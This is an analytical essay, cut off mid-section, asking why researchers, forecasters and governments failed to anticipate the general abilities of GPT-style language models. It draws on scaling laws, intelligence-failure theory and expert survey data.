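# Why experts failed to anticipate the generality of language models: a strategic-surprise postmortem

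## Language models, scaling and generality

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a sentence, it estimates how likely each possible next word is. It can write whole pages by repeatedly adding a likely next word. Between 2018 and 2023, the San Francisco company OpenAI built a series of these models, training them mostly to predict the next word. The models turned out to be able to translate, answer factual questions, correct grammar, do some arithmetic and write computer code. Most machine-learning researchers and professional forecasters had not expected such a simple method to produce such a wide range of abilities. Scholars of intelligence failures have long studied similar surprises, from Pearl Harbor to the Yom Kippur War of 1973, by asking what people knew beforehand and why they were still surprised. Asking the same questions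 about language models requires a little technical background.

The models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each model contains a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose outcome depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's probabilities for the next token with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the token the network is trained to predict.

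Researchers measure how well a language model predicts text by its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, averaged over a test text. A lower loss means better prediction. A model that typically gives the true token a one-in-ten chance has a loss of 2.30 nats (using natural logarithms), equivalent to 3.32 bits (using base-two logarithms).

Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, roughly six per parameter for each training token. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3.14 × 10^23 operations. The usual unit is the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that does 10^15 operations a second for one day. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports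 that training the model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

### From one system per task to one model for many

A firm that wanted software to translate text and to tell favourable film reviews from hostile ones used to build two systems. For each, it collected thousands of examples with the right answer attached, and it often designed the network to suit the task. Researchers reused some parts, such as ready-made numerical representations of words, but each finished system did one job. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) called these systems "narrow experts rather than competent generalists" in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*.

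GPT-1, in 2018, was a partial step towards a general model. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues first trained a network to predict the text of more than 7,000 unpublished books, a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tuned it for each task separately, which meant continuing the training on labelled examples of that task. With hardly any change to the network, the method beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets, even though other researchers had designed the competing systems specifically for those tasks. Pretraining on plain text therefore helped with many tasks, but each one still needed its own labelled data and its own adjusted copy of the model.

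A year later, OpenAI tried leaving out the second stage with GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, about thirteen times as many as GPT-1, and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. To get a summary, the researchers put "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and let the model continue. When they removed that hint, the summarization score fell by 6.4 points, which is decent evidence that a few characters of prompt determined which task the model performed.

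GPT-2's results were uneven. On a reading comprehension test it scored 55, compared with 89 for people, but still matched or beat three of four baseline systems trained on the test's roughly 127,000 examples. Its summaries barely outscored three sentences picked at random from the article. It answered 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions correctly. It translated French into English badly, but its ability to translate at all was surprising because the researchers had filtered out foreign-language pages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French in the training data. Radford and colleagues wrote that, for practical purposes, this kind of performance was "still far from use-able".

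GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many parameters. Its new feature was few-shot learning, in which the user writes a handful of worked examples into the prompt (typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 paper's tests), followed by an unfinished one for the model to complete. For example, a prompt might contain several clumsy English sentences with their corrections, then a clumsy sentence for the model to correct. The parameters do not change, so the model needs no further training and no separate copy for each task. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, noted that GPT-2 had mostly lacked this ability.

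On one trivia test, GPT-3 scored 71.2 percent this way, compared with 60.5 percent for the best fine-tuned system that also answered without looking anything up. On the factual questions where GPT-2 had scored 4.1 percent, GPT-3 scored 29.9 percent, still below the fine-tuned best of 36.6 percent. It did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it could almost never unscramble a word spelled backwards.

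ChatGPT followed in November 2022. By then OpenAI had further trained its models on people's ratings of their answers, so users could ask for what they wanted instead of writing the opening of a document for the model to continue. The independent writer Gwern, in a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), describes ChatGPT as a somewhat improved version of an earlier instruction-following model with a more convenient web interface. That seems a fair description of the engineering, but ChatGPT also showed for the first time that people with no technical training could put one model to hundreds of uses. GPT-4, released in March 2023, accepted images as well as text and passed a range of exams written for humans, including a simulated bar exam.

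### Why predicting text might demand general ability

Nobody trained GPT-3 specifically to do addition, but the GPT-2 paper gives an argument for why it might learn some. The web is full of tasks that come with their answers. For example, an article quotes a French remark and then gives the English, or someone asks a question on a forum and someone else replies. Predicting the second half of such a passage amounts to doing the task. A system for one task estimates p(output | input), while a general system has to estimate p(output | input, task). Since ordinary language can state the task, the task, input and output can all be written as one string of text, and a perfect predictor of that string would also predict the output perfectly. Radford and colleagues saw that this guarantee holds only for a perfect predictor. It was an open question whether real training could get close to one.

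Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) explains the argument by following an imaginary model through its training. The loss is in bits per character, and the figures are illustrative. When the model guesses blindly, its loss is 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers the loss to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words (a text that mentions Jefferson may soon mention Washington) lowers it to a little under 3, and at around 2 the model's sentences start to make sense.

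From there, every gain is small and hard to achieve. A model that always chose correctly between "he" and "she" would save less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guessed, although any reader would notice the difference at once. Gwern's figure for people is about 0.7 bits per character. A good model is still a few tenths of a bit worse than that, and it has already learned the easy regularities. To close the gap, it has to get right such things as whether ice cream melts in a freezer, whether a character who died ten sentences ago can be speaking now, and where a line of reasoning is heading, which takes knowledge and inference.

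Gwern argues that a model does better by memorizing only at first, when a table of known sums is simpler to learn than the rule for addition. The table grows with every new sum in the training text but the rule does not, so with enough varied text the rule becomes the easier way to lower the loss. That this happens inside GPT-3 was a conjecture.

Before GPT-3, Gwern had never found the larger argument convincing, and wrote that it felt "too much like a magic trick". The argument shows that a model with a low enough loss would have general abilities, but not that anyone can build one. Training might need more text than exists or an absurdly large network, and the available designs might level off early or keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. Theorists know of several methods that solve every problem in principle but would need a computer bigger than the universe. GPT-3 changed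 Gwern's mind because its loss was still falling as predicted.

The argument also has a logical gap that GPT-3 does not close. Its conclusion holds for a model that predicts as well as a person on *every* string, but the loss is an average. A model with a superhuman memory for names and stock phrases could match the human average and still reason worse than people do. Brown and colleagues raised the related concern that their training objective gives every token the same weight, regardless of its importance. They expected pure text prediction to run into limits and listed learning from human judgments among the likely remedies. OpenAI did roughly that in developing ChatGPT.

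### What the scaling law predicts

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computation while keeping the method much the same. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how quickly scaling lowers the loss. They trained many models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss follows a power law, meaning that each doubling of scale lowers it by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters, for instance, lowers the loss by about 5%. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. The proportions of the network hardly affected the loss.

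Brown and colleagues extended the curve by another two orders of magnitude of computation and saw little or no departure from it. Their fit, as Gwern quotes it, is

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is training computation in petaflop/s-days. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or about 0.90. For GPT-3, C is 3,640, and 3,640^(−0.048) is about 0.675, so the predicted loss is 2.57 × 0.675, or 1.73. A thousand times more computation makes C 3.64 million and the loss about 1.24, a further drop of 28 percent.

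Gwern also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but this appears to mix units. The 3.3 is the base-two logarithm of 10, so it is in bits. The 1.73 is almost certainly in nats, because Kaplan and colleagues state their losses in nats and their curve gives about 1.76 for the same amount of computation. GPT-2's loss in nats is about 2.30, so the fall to 1.73 is about 25 percent, and even that is rough because the two models were tested on different texts. If anything, the correction makes the episode stranger, because a smaller fall in loss accompanied the same sevenfold rise in the score on those factual questions.

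The figure of 1.24 is more an arithmetic exercise than a forecast. Text is partly unpredictable even to an ideal reader, so the loss cannot keep falling towards zero. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their laws would have to break down at or before roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.7 nats per token, give or take a factor of ten, and 3.64 million petaflop/s-days is far beyond that. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains that a formula other researchers proposed in 2022 has a constant term for the unpredictability of the text itself. There was also no settled theory of why the curve has this shape, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still lists that as an open question.

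The more serious limit for anyone trying to foresee GPT-3 is that the formula gives only a model's average prediction error, not its ability at particular tasks such as translation or arithmetic. Average scores across 42 benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems used to compare models) did rise fairly steadily with size, so prediction error was some guide to overall performance, though a poor one to performance on individual tasks. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, for example, putting fill-in-the-blank examples in the prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 percent but raised GPT-3's by 10 percent, and no one could have predicted that reversal from the formula.

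Kaplan and colleagues had made the same point before GPT-3 appeared, comparing the loss to the growth of an economy, which is smooth overall but can't be used to predict which technologies will drive it. Researchers still dispute whether new abilities arrive abruptly or only appear to. After working out the 1.24 figure, Gwern wrote "I don't know" in answer to his own question about what a model at that level would be able to do.

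### Generality as a matter of degree

Generality is the ability of one trained model to do many kinds of task it was not separately trained for. A model is more general if it covers more kinds of task, does them better, or needs less help with each new one. GPT-1 needed a labelled dataset and a round of fine-tuning for each new task. GPT-3 often needed only a few dozen examples, and ChatGPT often needed only a request in plain English.

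The definition does not specify how a model performs many tasks. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the prompt or recognized one it had seen in training, and they suspected that this varied by task. In either case, users can do many different tasks with a single model.

Generality is also different from human-level intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played chess better than any human but had no generality. GPT-3 was quite general, yet it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. As of late 2026, the successors of these models work as agents, often finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

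## What counts as a strategic surprise

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper by Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) for Stanford's Hoover Institution, defines a strategic surprise as an unexpected development that alters a "strategic domain", overturns basic planning assumptions, catches key decision makers unprepared, and demands a major response. Under this definition, surprising academic experts is not enough, and a wrong prediction may not be either. If forecasters expect a model to score 50 on a test and it scores 70, perhaps nobody has to change a plan.

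Langan Riekhof and Lin mention language models as a technology that spread quickly and as a tool for analysts. Their worked example from AI is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose 2025 model shocked Washington. They do not ask whether the generality of language models meets their definition, and people can reasonably dispute whether it does.

Most earlier writing on surprise concerns military attack. Efraim Kam, an Israeli scholar of intelligence, described three dimensions of surprise, which *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025) lists as a gap between what the victim expected and what happened, a lack of preparation (especially for the time and place), and an inability to respond effectively after the event. *Surprise Attack* (Chorev, 1996) gives a slightly different list, with failure of warning as a separate element. It explains that the more mistaken the victim's assumptions are, the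 later and vaguer the warning is and the less ready the forces are. These elements are matters of degree, so a country can be badly wrong about an event and still cope with it fairly well.

Tactical surprise is narrower than strategic surprise. Robert Haddick, writing in Small Wars Journal in 2012, takes the distinction from a declassified CIA essay. Tactical warning concerns a particular attack and allows commanders to alert the forces they already have. Strategic warning concerns longer-term developments and comes early enough for officials to move money, draw up plans and start new programs. Haddick counts Pearl Harbor as a tactical surprise because the United States had spent decades planning for a war with Japan. Langan Riekhof and Lin count it as strategic, apparently mostly because of its consequences. Haddick's usage is more helpful for a postmortem, since it is hard to tell from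 the size of the damage which belief was wrong.

A failure to act on a warning is not always a strategic surprise. Decision makers who don't believe the warning can still be surprised. But if they believe it and decide to accept the risk, they have made a policy choice, perhaps a bad one, and better forecasts would not have helped them.

### Situational and fundamental surprise

Zvi Lanir, an Israeli scholar who studied the Yom Kippur War, distinguished between situational and fundamental surprise. A situational surprise is about a particular event and leaves the victim's basic picture of the world intact, while a fundamental surprise shows that picture to be wrong. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Don't Design for Threats, Design for Surprise* illustrates the difference with a lottery. Winning with a ticket you bought is a situational surprise, and winning without having bought one is a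 fundamental surprise.

*Fundamental On Situational Surprise* (Wears and Webb, 2011) lists four differences that Lanir identified between situational and fundamental surprises. A fundamental surprise refutes basic beliefs about how things work, while a situational one is compatible with them. People can say in advance what to watch for in the situational case but not in the fundamental one. Learning from a situational surprise seems easy, while learning from a fundamental one is hard. Finally, advance information can prevent a situational surprise. For example, a general who learns the hour of an attack can call up the reserves. Advance news of a fundamental surprise is itself a shock, because it contradicts what people believe.

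Wears and Webb studied a hospital where a situational surprise and a fundamental surprise occurred together. A network component failed, and nearly all the hospital's computer systems went down for 67 hours. The managers had seen a similar failure 13 years earlier, so this was a situational surprise. Then the technicians found they could not restart the system, because an abandoned project had changed the permissions on the start-up files years before without their knowledge. This was a fundamental surprise, because it showed the technicians that they had misunderstood the system they ran. The hospital's review produced 104 lessons, mostly local and technical, but the more disturbing discovery hardly spread beyond the technicians. Wears and Webb call this a classic error, in which people reinterpret a fundamental surprise as a situational one.

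Fundamental and situational surprises are not always easy to tell apart. Lanir, who was asking about the nation's beliefs, called the 1973 war a fundamental surprise for Israel because it discredited the country's image of its own strength. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”*, considers the intelligence service's list of threats instead, and calls the same war situational because the service was already watching the two armies that attacked.

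### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence officers also sort questions by whether anyone knows the answer. Nye (1996), in *Testimony of Joseph Nye*, told a US government commission that a secret is something one can steal, such as the size of the warhead on a Soviet missile, while stealing can't resolve a mystery because the people one would steal from don't know the answer either. His example of a mystery was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in Russia a year later, which Yeltsin himself could not have known.

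Gregory Treverton, who managed the writing of US national intelligence estimates, makes nearly the same distinction in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, but he calls questions that have answers puzzles rather than secrets. A puzzle can't be solved until a missing piece of information is found. A mystery depends on the future interaction of many factors, so an analyst can only identify the important ones and reason about how they have interacted before. Collecting more information may even make a mystery harder to analyze by burying the useful clues. Nye thought that a secret might call for a spy, but that mysteries called for open sources and several groups of analysts working on the same question.

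### The Soviet bomb, Sputnik and the Iranian revolution

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that this was at least five years earlier than US intelligence had estimated, but that figure looks too high. The July 1948 CIA memorandum they cite gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, about four years after the actual test, and mid-1950 as the earliest possible date, less than a year after it.

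American officials expected a Soviet bomb eventually, so the surprise was mostly situational. It was still strategic, since it ended the American monopoly and helped push the United States towards thermonuclear weapons. The Soviet program's progress was a secret in Nye's sense, because people in Moscow knew about it. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) attributes the early test partly to information that Soviet spies stole from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory.

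Ryan and Keeley, writing in the CIA's own journal, show that Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, did not surprise the White House, although it is usually described as a surprise to the whole United States. A CIA official advised in September 1954 that launching a small satellite within three years was "almost certainly feasible". The Soviet government announced in 1955 that it intended to launch one. An intelligence estimate that December gave 1958 as a possible date, and another in March 1957 concluded that the Soviets could do it before the end of the year. They launched Sputnik on 4 October. Ryan and Keeley have an obvious interest in clearing the agency, but the estimates include dates, and it is hard to read them as anything other than warnings.

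President Eisenhower had chosen a satellite project with better scientific instruments over an Army proposal that could have been ready about a year sooner. He had warning that the Soviet Union might launch first, but thought that being second would matter little. The public reaction was a mystery, and he misjudged it. Many Americans thought of the Soviet Union as technically backward, so for them the surprise was closer to a fundamental one. Congress and the administration then made large changes, including creating a new military research agency in 1958. Langan Riekhof and Lin list Sputnik as a strategic surprise, which fits awkwardly with their requirement that decision makers be unprepared, unless it was the panic that decision makers were unprepared for.

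The Iranian revolution of 1979 was a deeper failure. Bar calls it a fundamental surprise for the American, British, French and Israeli services, which had not studied the religious opposition or how much support it had. They had relied on SAVAK, the Shah's secret police, to judge the country's stability, and secret police rarely admit that they are failing at their main job. The outcome was a mystery because it depended on what millions of Iranians would do. The Shah was hiding one important secret, his cancer, but a spy who discovered it would still not have known how they would act. The new government remained an enigma for years because the foreign services had few people who understood it.

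Iran is the most similar of these cases to language models, because nobody knew the outcome beforehand and the observers with the best access got it wrong.

### Does the generality of language models qualify?

Firms and lawmakers planned on the assumption that each task needs its own trained system. Firms budgeted for labelled data one task at a time. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 assigned most AI systems to risk classes by their intended purpose, such as screening job applicants. A model that can screen applicants, tutor children and write software has no single intended purpose, and legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models before they passed the act in 2024.

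However, the assumption arguably weakened over several years rather than with one paper. GPT-1 had already reused one pretrained network for many tasks in 2018, and GPT-3 still lost to specialized systems on many tests. The diagnosis would be wrong if plans from 2018 or 2019 showed that large laboratories and governments generally expected one text-trained model to serve many purposes. OpenAI did aim at general systems from its founding, though not necessarily ones that learned by predicting text.

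It isn't simple to establish whether generality was unexpected. Radford and colleagues explained in 2019 how a text predictor might learn many tasks, and Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicted GPT-3's loss quite well, but neither paper listed the abilities to expect. It also doesn't matter much that a few people expected generality, since by Langan Riekhof and Lin's account DeepSeek shocked policymakers without shocking most AI researchers. A more serious difficulty is that many people may have had no expectation at all. Few surveys before 2020 asked whether a single text predictor would do tasks it had not been trained for, and the absence of a forecast is weaker evidence of a wrong belief than a recorded forecast. A broad set of forecasts dated before May 2020 that gave GPT-3's abilities a good chance would refute the claim that generality was unexpected.

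The requirement that decision makers be unprepared rules out 2020 almost entirely, because GPT-3 surprised researchers but few ministers had heard of it. The case that governments were unprepared begins with ChatGPT in November 2022. By then, European governments were already drafting rules for general-purpose systems, and the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China that October. But the American rules were chiefly a response to weapons development and surveillance, and hardly any government had staff who could test a general model. Britain announced a taskforce for such work only in April 2023. This part of the argument would be weaker if a government had made a contingency plan before ChatGPT for a general model that the public adopted within weeks.

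Governments did respond on a large scale. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations, and days later 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Perhaps these governments were reacting to ChatGPT's fame and not to its generality. Langan Riekhof and Lin also concede that calling a surprise strategic is "a somewhat discretionary decision", because policymakers choose how strongly to react. Taken too far, this makes the definition circular, because any event that made policymakers panic would qualify.

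The content of the government response gives a partial answer. A reporting rule based on training computation makes sense only if officials believe that larger models become more capable in general, whatever their makers intend them for. But the rule was easy to undo, and President Trump revoked the order that created it in January 2025. So there is good evidence that governments responded to generality, but the test itself is weak.

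The generality of language models counts as a strategic surprise for governments from about the end of 2022. In 2020 it was a surprise, possibly a fundamental one, to researchers in the field, but few policymakers were paying attention.

### Who was surprised, and by what

For researchers, the important dates are 2019 and 2020, when GPT-2 and then GPT-3 did tasks for which nobody had separately trained them. Anyone who thought this required labelled data for each task, or a new kind of design, was wrong about something basic. They may still have imagined the alternative, though. Bar defines a fundamental surprise as a scenario that nobody considered possible, and GPT-3 does not meet that definition because the GPT-2 paper had already described the idea. But Bar also counts the atomic bomb as a fundamental surprise for Japan, whose leaders knew of the technology and thought it infeasible.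 Many researchers regarded scaling in much the same way, so for them the surprise seems to have been fundamental.

Professional forecasters made a different mistake. In 2021, when GPT-3 was already public, some of them predicted how models would score on several benchmarks a year later, and models did much better than predicted on some of the hardest ones. These forecasters expected progress but underestimated its speed, so their surprise was situational.

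The laboratories were surprised too, though less by the general direction. OpenAI's researchers expected larger models to predict text better, but they did not expect GPT-2 to translate French. Three years later the company released ChatGPT as a "research preview" and did not foresee how many people would use it. Google had language models of comparable ability, so its managers' alarm that December was mainly about the threat to their search business.

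Governments were surprised last, in the months after ChatGPT's release, as much by how fast it spread as by what it could do. Langan Riekhof and Lin treat unexpected diffusion as a separate category of technological surprise, and language models are one of their examples. The experts' failure to foresee general language models was therefore several errors, made by different people up to four years apart. Even with better benchmark forecasts in 2021, ministries would still have lacked staff who could test a model.

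### Where the analogy is weak

Much of the theory of strategic surprise assumes an opponent who reacts, though intelligence scholars also study other kinds of surprise. The Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise*, for example, includes American misjudgments of partners, such as the Afghan forces that collapsed in 2021. An attacker who finds the victim ready can change the date or call off the attack. With language models there was no attacker, and the relation between a model's size and its loss does not change because someone has noticed it, so in this respect warning should have been easier than in wartime.

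There was also no plan to uncover. Before OpenAI trained GPT-3, a spy inside the company could have learned how large the model would be, but not what it would be able to do, because no one there knew. That question resembles one of Nye's mysteries, but unlike the question about Yeltsin, it could be settled by anyone with enough computing power to train the model, at a cost that outside estimates put at a few million dollars. Neither "secret" nor "mystery" quite fits a question that an experiment can answer. Intelligence services usually cannot run experiments to predict a revolution, but for a question like this one, the practical advice is to run the experiment, or to run smaller ones and extrapolate.

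The generality of language models also had no single arrival date. An attack begins at a certain hour, so investigators can measure how much warning the victim had. If generality arrived with GPT-2, experts had very little warning, but if it arrived with ChatGPT, they had more than three years of published papers. An investigator who picks the date afterwards can therefore make the experts look almost blameless or almost negligent.

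Deception played no obvious part at first, since OpenAI published the sizes, training methods and test results of its early models, including the failures. Ordinary secrecy came later. The company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months afterwards without disclosing its size. During those months there was a secret that could have been stolen, and Nye's advice about open sources is less useful when laboratories stop publishing.

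The lessons about the surprised party carry over, but most of those that depend on catching an enemy's preparations do not. As Shapira reads them, Kam and Lanir both held that surprise comes partly from how the victim interprets events, which can happen without an attacker. The Sputnik case is a reason to check separately whether anyone gave a warning and whether anyone acted on it. Bar's point about slow recovery also applies, because a government that has never employed experts on a subject, whether Iranian clerics or neural networks, cannot produce them in a few weeks.

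The easiest mistake to repeat is probably treating the GPT-3 episode as an error of timing. A forecaster who does this will move the next set of predicted dates a few years earlier. That may improve the forecasts, but it would not correct the mistaken belief many researchers held about what training on text could produce.

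## What experts predicted and what happened

An investigator needs forecasts that people wrote down before they knew the outcome to tell an error of timing from a mistaken belief. Statements made afterwards are easier to find. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in machine learning, told a US Senate committee that he and many others had been "surprised by the giant leap realized by systems like ChatGPT". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said he had thought it would be "hundreds of years before anything even remotely like a human mind". *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 Planned Obsolescence essay by the grantmaker Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, quotes both men.

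In a 2018 lecture quoted in a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that language systems worked much better when people gave them "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever" and let them acquire it themselves. He was right about the method before GPT-2 existed, but when he left Google in May 2023, he said he had until recently thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more.

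Hindsight bias usually leads people to exaggerate what they foresaw, because an outcome seems more foreseeable once they know it. These three speakers instead admitted they were surprised, which is a reason to believe them. But we can't tell from their admissions what they would have predicted in, say, 2019, and reporters have little reason to interview researchers who weren't surprised.

Machine-learning researchers rarely register predictions, so forecasts recorded before GPT-3 are scarce. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, was an exception. In early 2016 he extrapolated the best scores on Atari video games, both linearly and exponentially, and a year later he reviewed the results. Similar records for language models from those years are hard to find, so the evidence for what the field expected before GPT-3 comes mostly from two surveys.

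### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of machine-learning researchers from May and June 2016. The team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The survey covered 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, with a random group of 24 to 52 respondents assigned to each. Respondents estimated when a well-funded laboratory would be able to get a machine to do the task within a year if it chose to. Some gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of this, and the others gave the chance of it within 10, 25 and 50 years.

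Patrick Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, later checked which tasks AI systems had publicly done by February 2023. He used only the answers from respondents who named years. The table shows 13 of the 32 tasks.

| Task | Even chance by | Done by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert with web access | 2021 | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | Yes |
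| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | Yes |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | Yes |
| Transcribe noisy, accented speech as well as a person | 2026 | Yes |
| Provide telephone banking as well as a person | 2022 | No |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2023 | No |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | No |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Yes |
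| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2020 | No |
| Beat the best players at Starcraft 2 | 2021 | No |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 2021 | No |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2021 | No |

Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been done (7 to 15, allowing for doubtful cases) and that the researchers' answers had implied about 9. He concluded that they had forecast fairly well. They would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, or two-thirds as long.

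The total came out right largely because errors in opposite directions cancelled. Researchers gave eight of the tasks at least an even chance by the date Levermore used, and four of those (Starcraft, Angry Birds, Atari and laundry) didn't happen. Six of the 24 tasks they thought less likely did happen. One was generating video from a new angle. The other five, which all involved speech, text or code, were the four dated 2026 in the table and explaining a game-playing program's moves in plain language.

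Levermore's accuracy measure supports the same conclusion. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The researchers scored 0.21. Someone who had given all 32 tasks the same 28 percent chance (nine in 32) would have scored about 0.22. By this measure, the researchers' knowledge of which areas would advance first barely improved their accuracy. Those six unexpected successes account for roughly 70 percent of their total squared error.

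That score is somewhat unfair to the respondents, because Levermore rounded their forecasts down. If they gave a task a 10 percent chance by 2019 and 50 percent by 2026, he scored them as if they had said 10 percent for the whole period between those years. He also found that shuffling the forecasts at random among the tasks gave a much worse score of 0.31, and took this as evidence that researchers had some idea of the order in which AI would master the tasks. They probably did, but they misjudged where language tasks fell in that order.

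The late tasks are weaker evidence than the early ones. A laboratory whose system writes working Python code has shown that the task is feasible, but if no system has beaten the best Angry Birds players, that may be because nobody has tried very hard. After 2016 the large laboratories moved much of their effort from games to language, which may explain some of the lateness in games.

The size of the error on language also depends on how the survey asked the question. Planned Obsolescence dates the Python forecast to around 2026 and the achievement to 2021, so the forecast was about five years too late. Grace and colleagues' published figure, which pools answers to both versions of the question, is 8.2 years, or 2024. For the school essay, the pooled figure is the later one. It gives 2026, while respondents who named years gave an even chance by 2023. Levermore marked that task as not yet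 done in February 2023, but Cotra and Piper credited it to ChatGPT and GPT-4. If Cotra and Piper are right, the respondents who named years were nearly exact.

More basically, the survey did not measure whether researchers expected generality. Respondents estimated when AI would achieve each of 32 abilities, but not whether the same model would write essays, write Python and answer factual questions. A researcher could have got every date right while imagining 32 separate systems. The closest question to one about generality was when AI would play a randomly chosen computer game as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of play.

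### Long-range forecasts before and after ChatGPT

The 2016 survey also included a question about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This requires far more than generality, but respondents who had just learned that one model could do many tasks might reasonably have predicted an earlier date. Researchers have asked the question repeatedly, so the answers give a rough measure of when experts changed their minds.

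Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report the second survey from before GPT-3 in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They collected most of their answers in September and October 2019, about seven months after GPT-2, and the rest in March 2020. Their 296 respondents gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, compared with 2058 when the 2016 answers are recalculated in the same way. The 2019 definition was also easier to meet, since it required machines to do only 90 percent of economically relevant tasks, so if anything the researchers had come to expect slightly slower progress. Among 49 people who answered both surveys, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could be chance.

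The same survey shows a large change on one language task. Respondents in 2019 gave an even chance that an AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, while Zhang and colleagues give 2059 as the corresponding date from 2016. (The original paper had 2049, probably because it averaged the answers differently.) Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent progress in language processing explains the change. It seems that researchers had noticed this progress but did not think they could infer much from it about machine intelligence in general.

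GPT-3 made little difference to these forecasts. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace leads, repeated the 2016 questions almost word for word in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The survey received 738 responses between June and August, a response rate of 17 percent. Respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2059, which data cleaning later changed to 2060. The cleaned figure from the 2016 survey was 2061, so the date moved one year closer over six years that included GPT-2 and GPT-3.

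They also made poor predictions about particular language tasks. According to Planned Obsolescence, they expected AI to take years to write a good school history essay or answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert. ChatGPT appeared about four months after the survey closed, and GPT-4 about three and a half months after that. Researchers in 2022 may have predicted the essay task less accurately than some of those in 2016, despite having six more years of evidence.

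The big revision came in the next survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the responses of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Forecasts for narrow tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 dates moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average change of one year.

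The 2023 survey covered six conferences instead of two, but respondents from the original two gave very similar answers. The wording of the question affected the forecasts. In 2023, respondents asked to name years put the even chance 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities in fixed years put it 34 years away. This difference is larger than the 13-year change between the surveys. But both surveys mixed the two wordings, and even 34 years is less than the 37 that the 2022 survey found overall.

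Judging by the dated record, most of the field was shocked in 2023, three years after GPT-3. One explanation is that few researchers had used GPT-3 or thought about it much, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the first language models many of them tried. Another is that they were responding to the publicity. The surveys can't distinguish between the two. Forecasts for narrow tasks moved by only a year while the general forecast moved by 13, which suggests that researchers were changing their view of AI as a whole more than of any particular ability. That is roughly what we would expect whether they had just discovered the models' generality or had read a lot of headlines.

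### The 2021 benchmark contest

Benchmarks allow a more precise test of forecasts, because nobody has to judge afterwards whether a system has really "written a good essay". In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score any system would have reached by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000.

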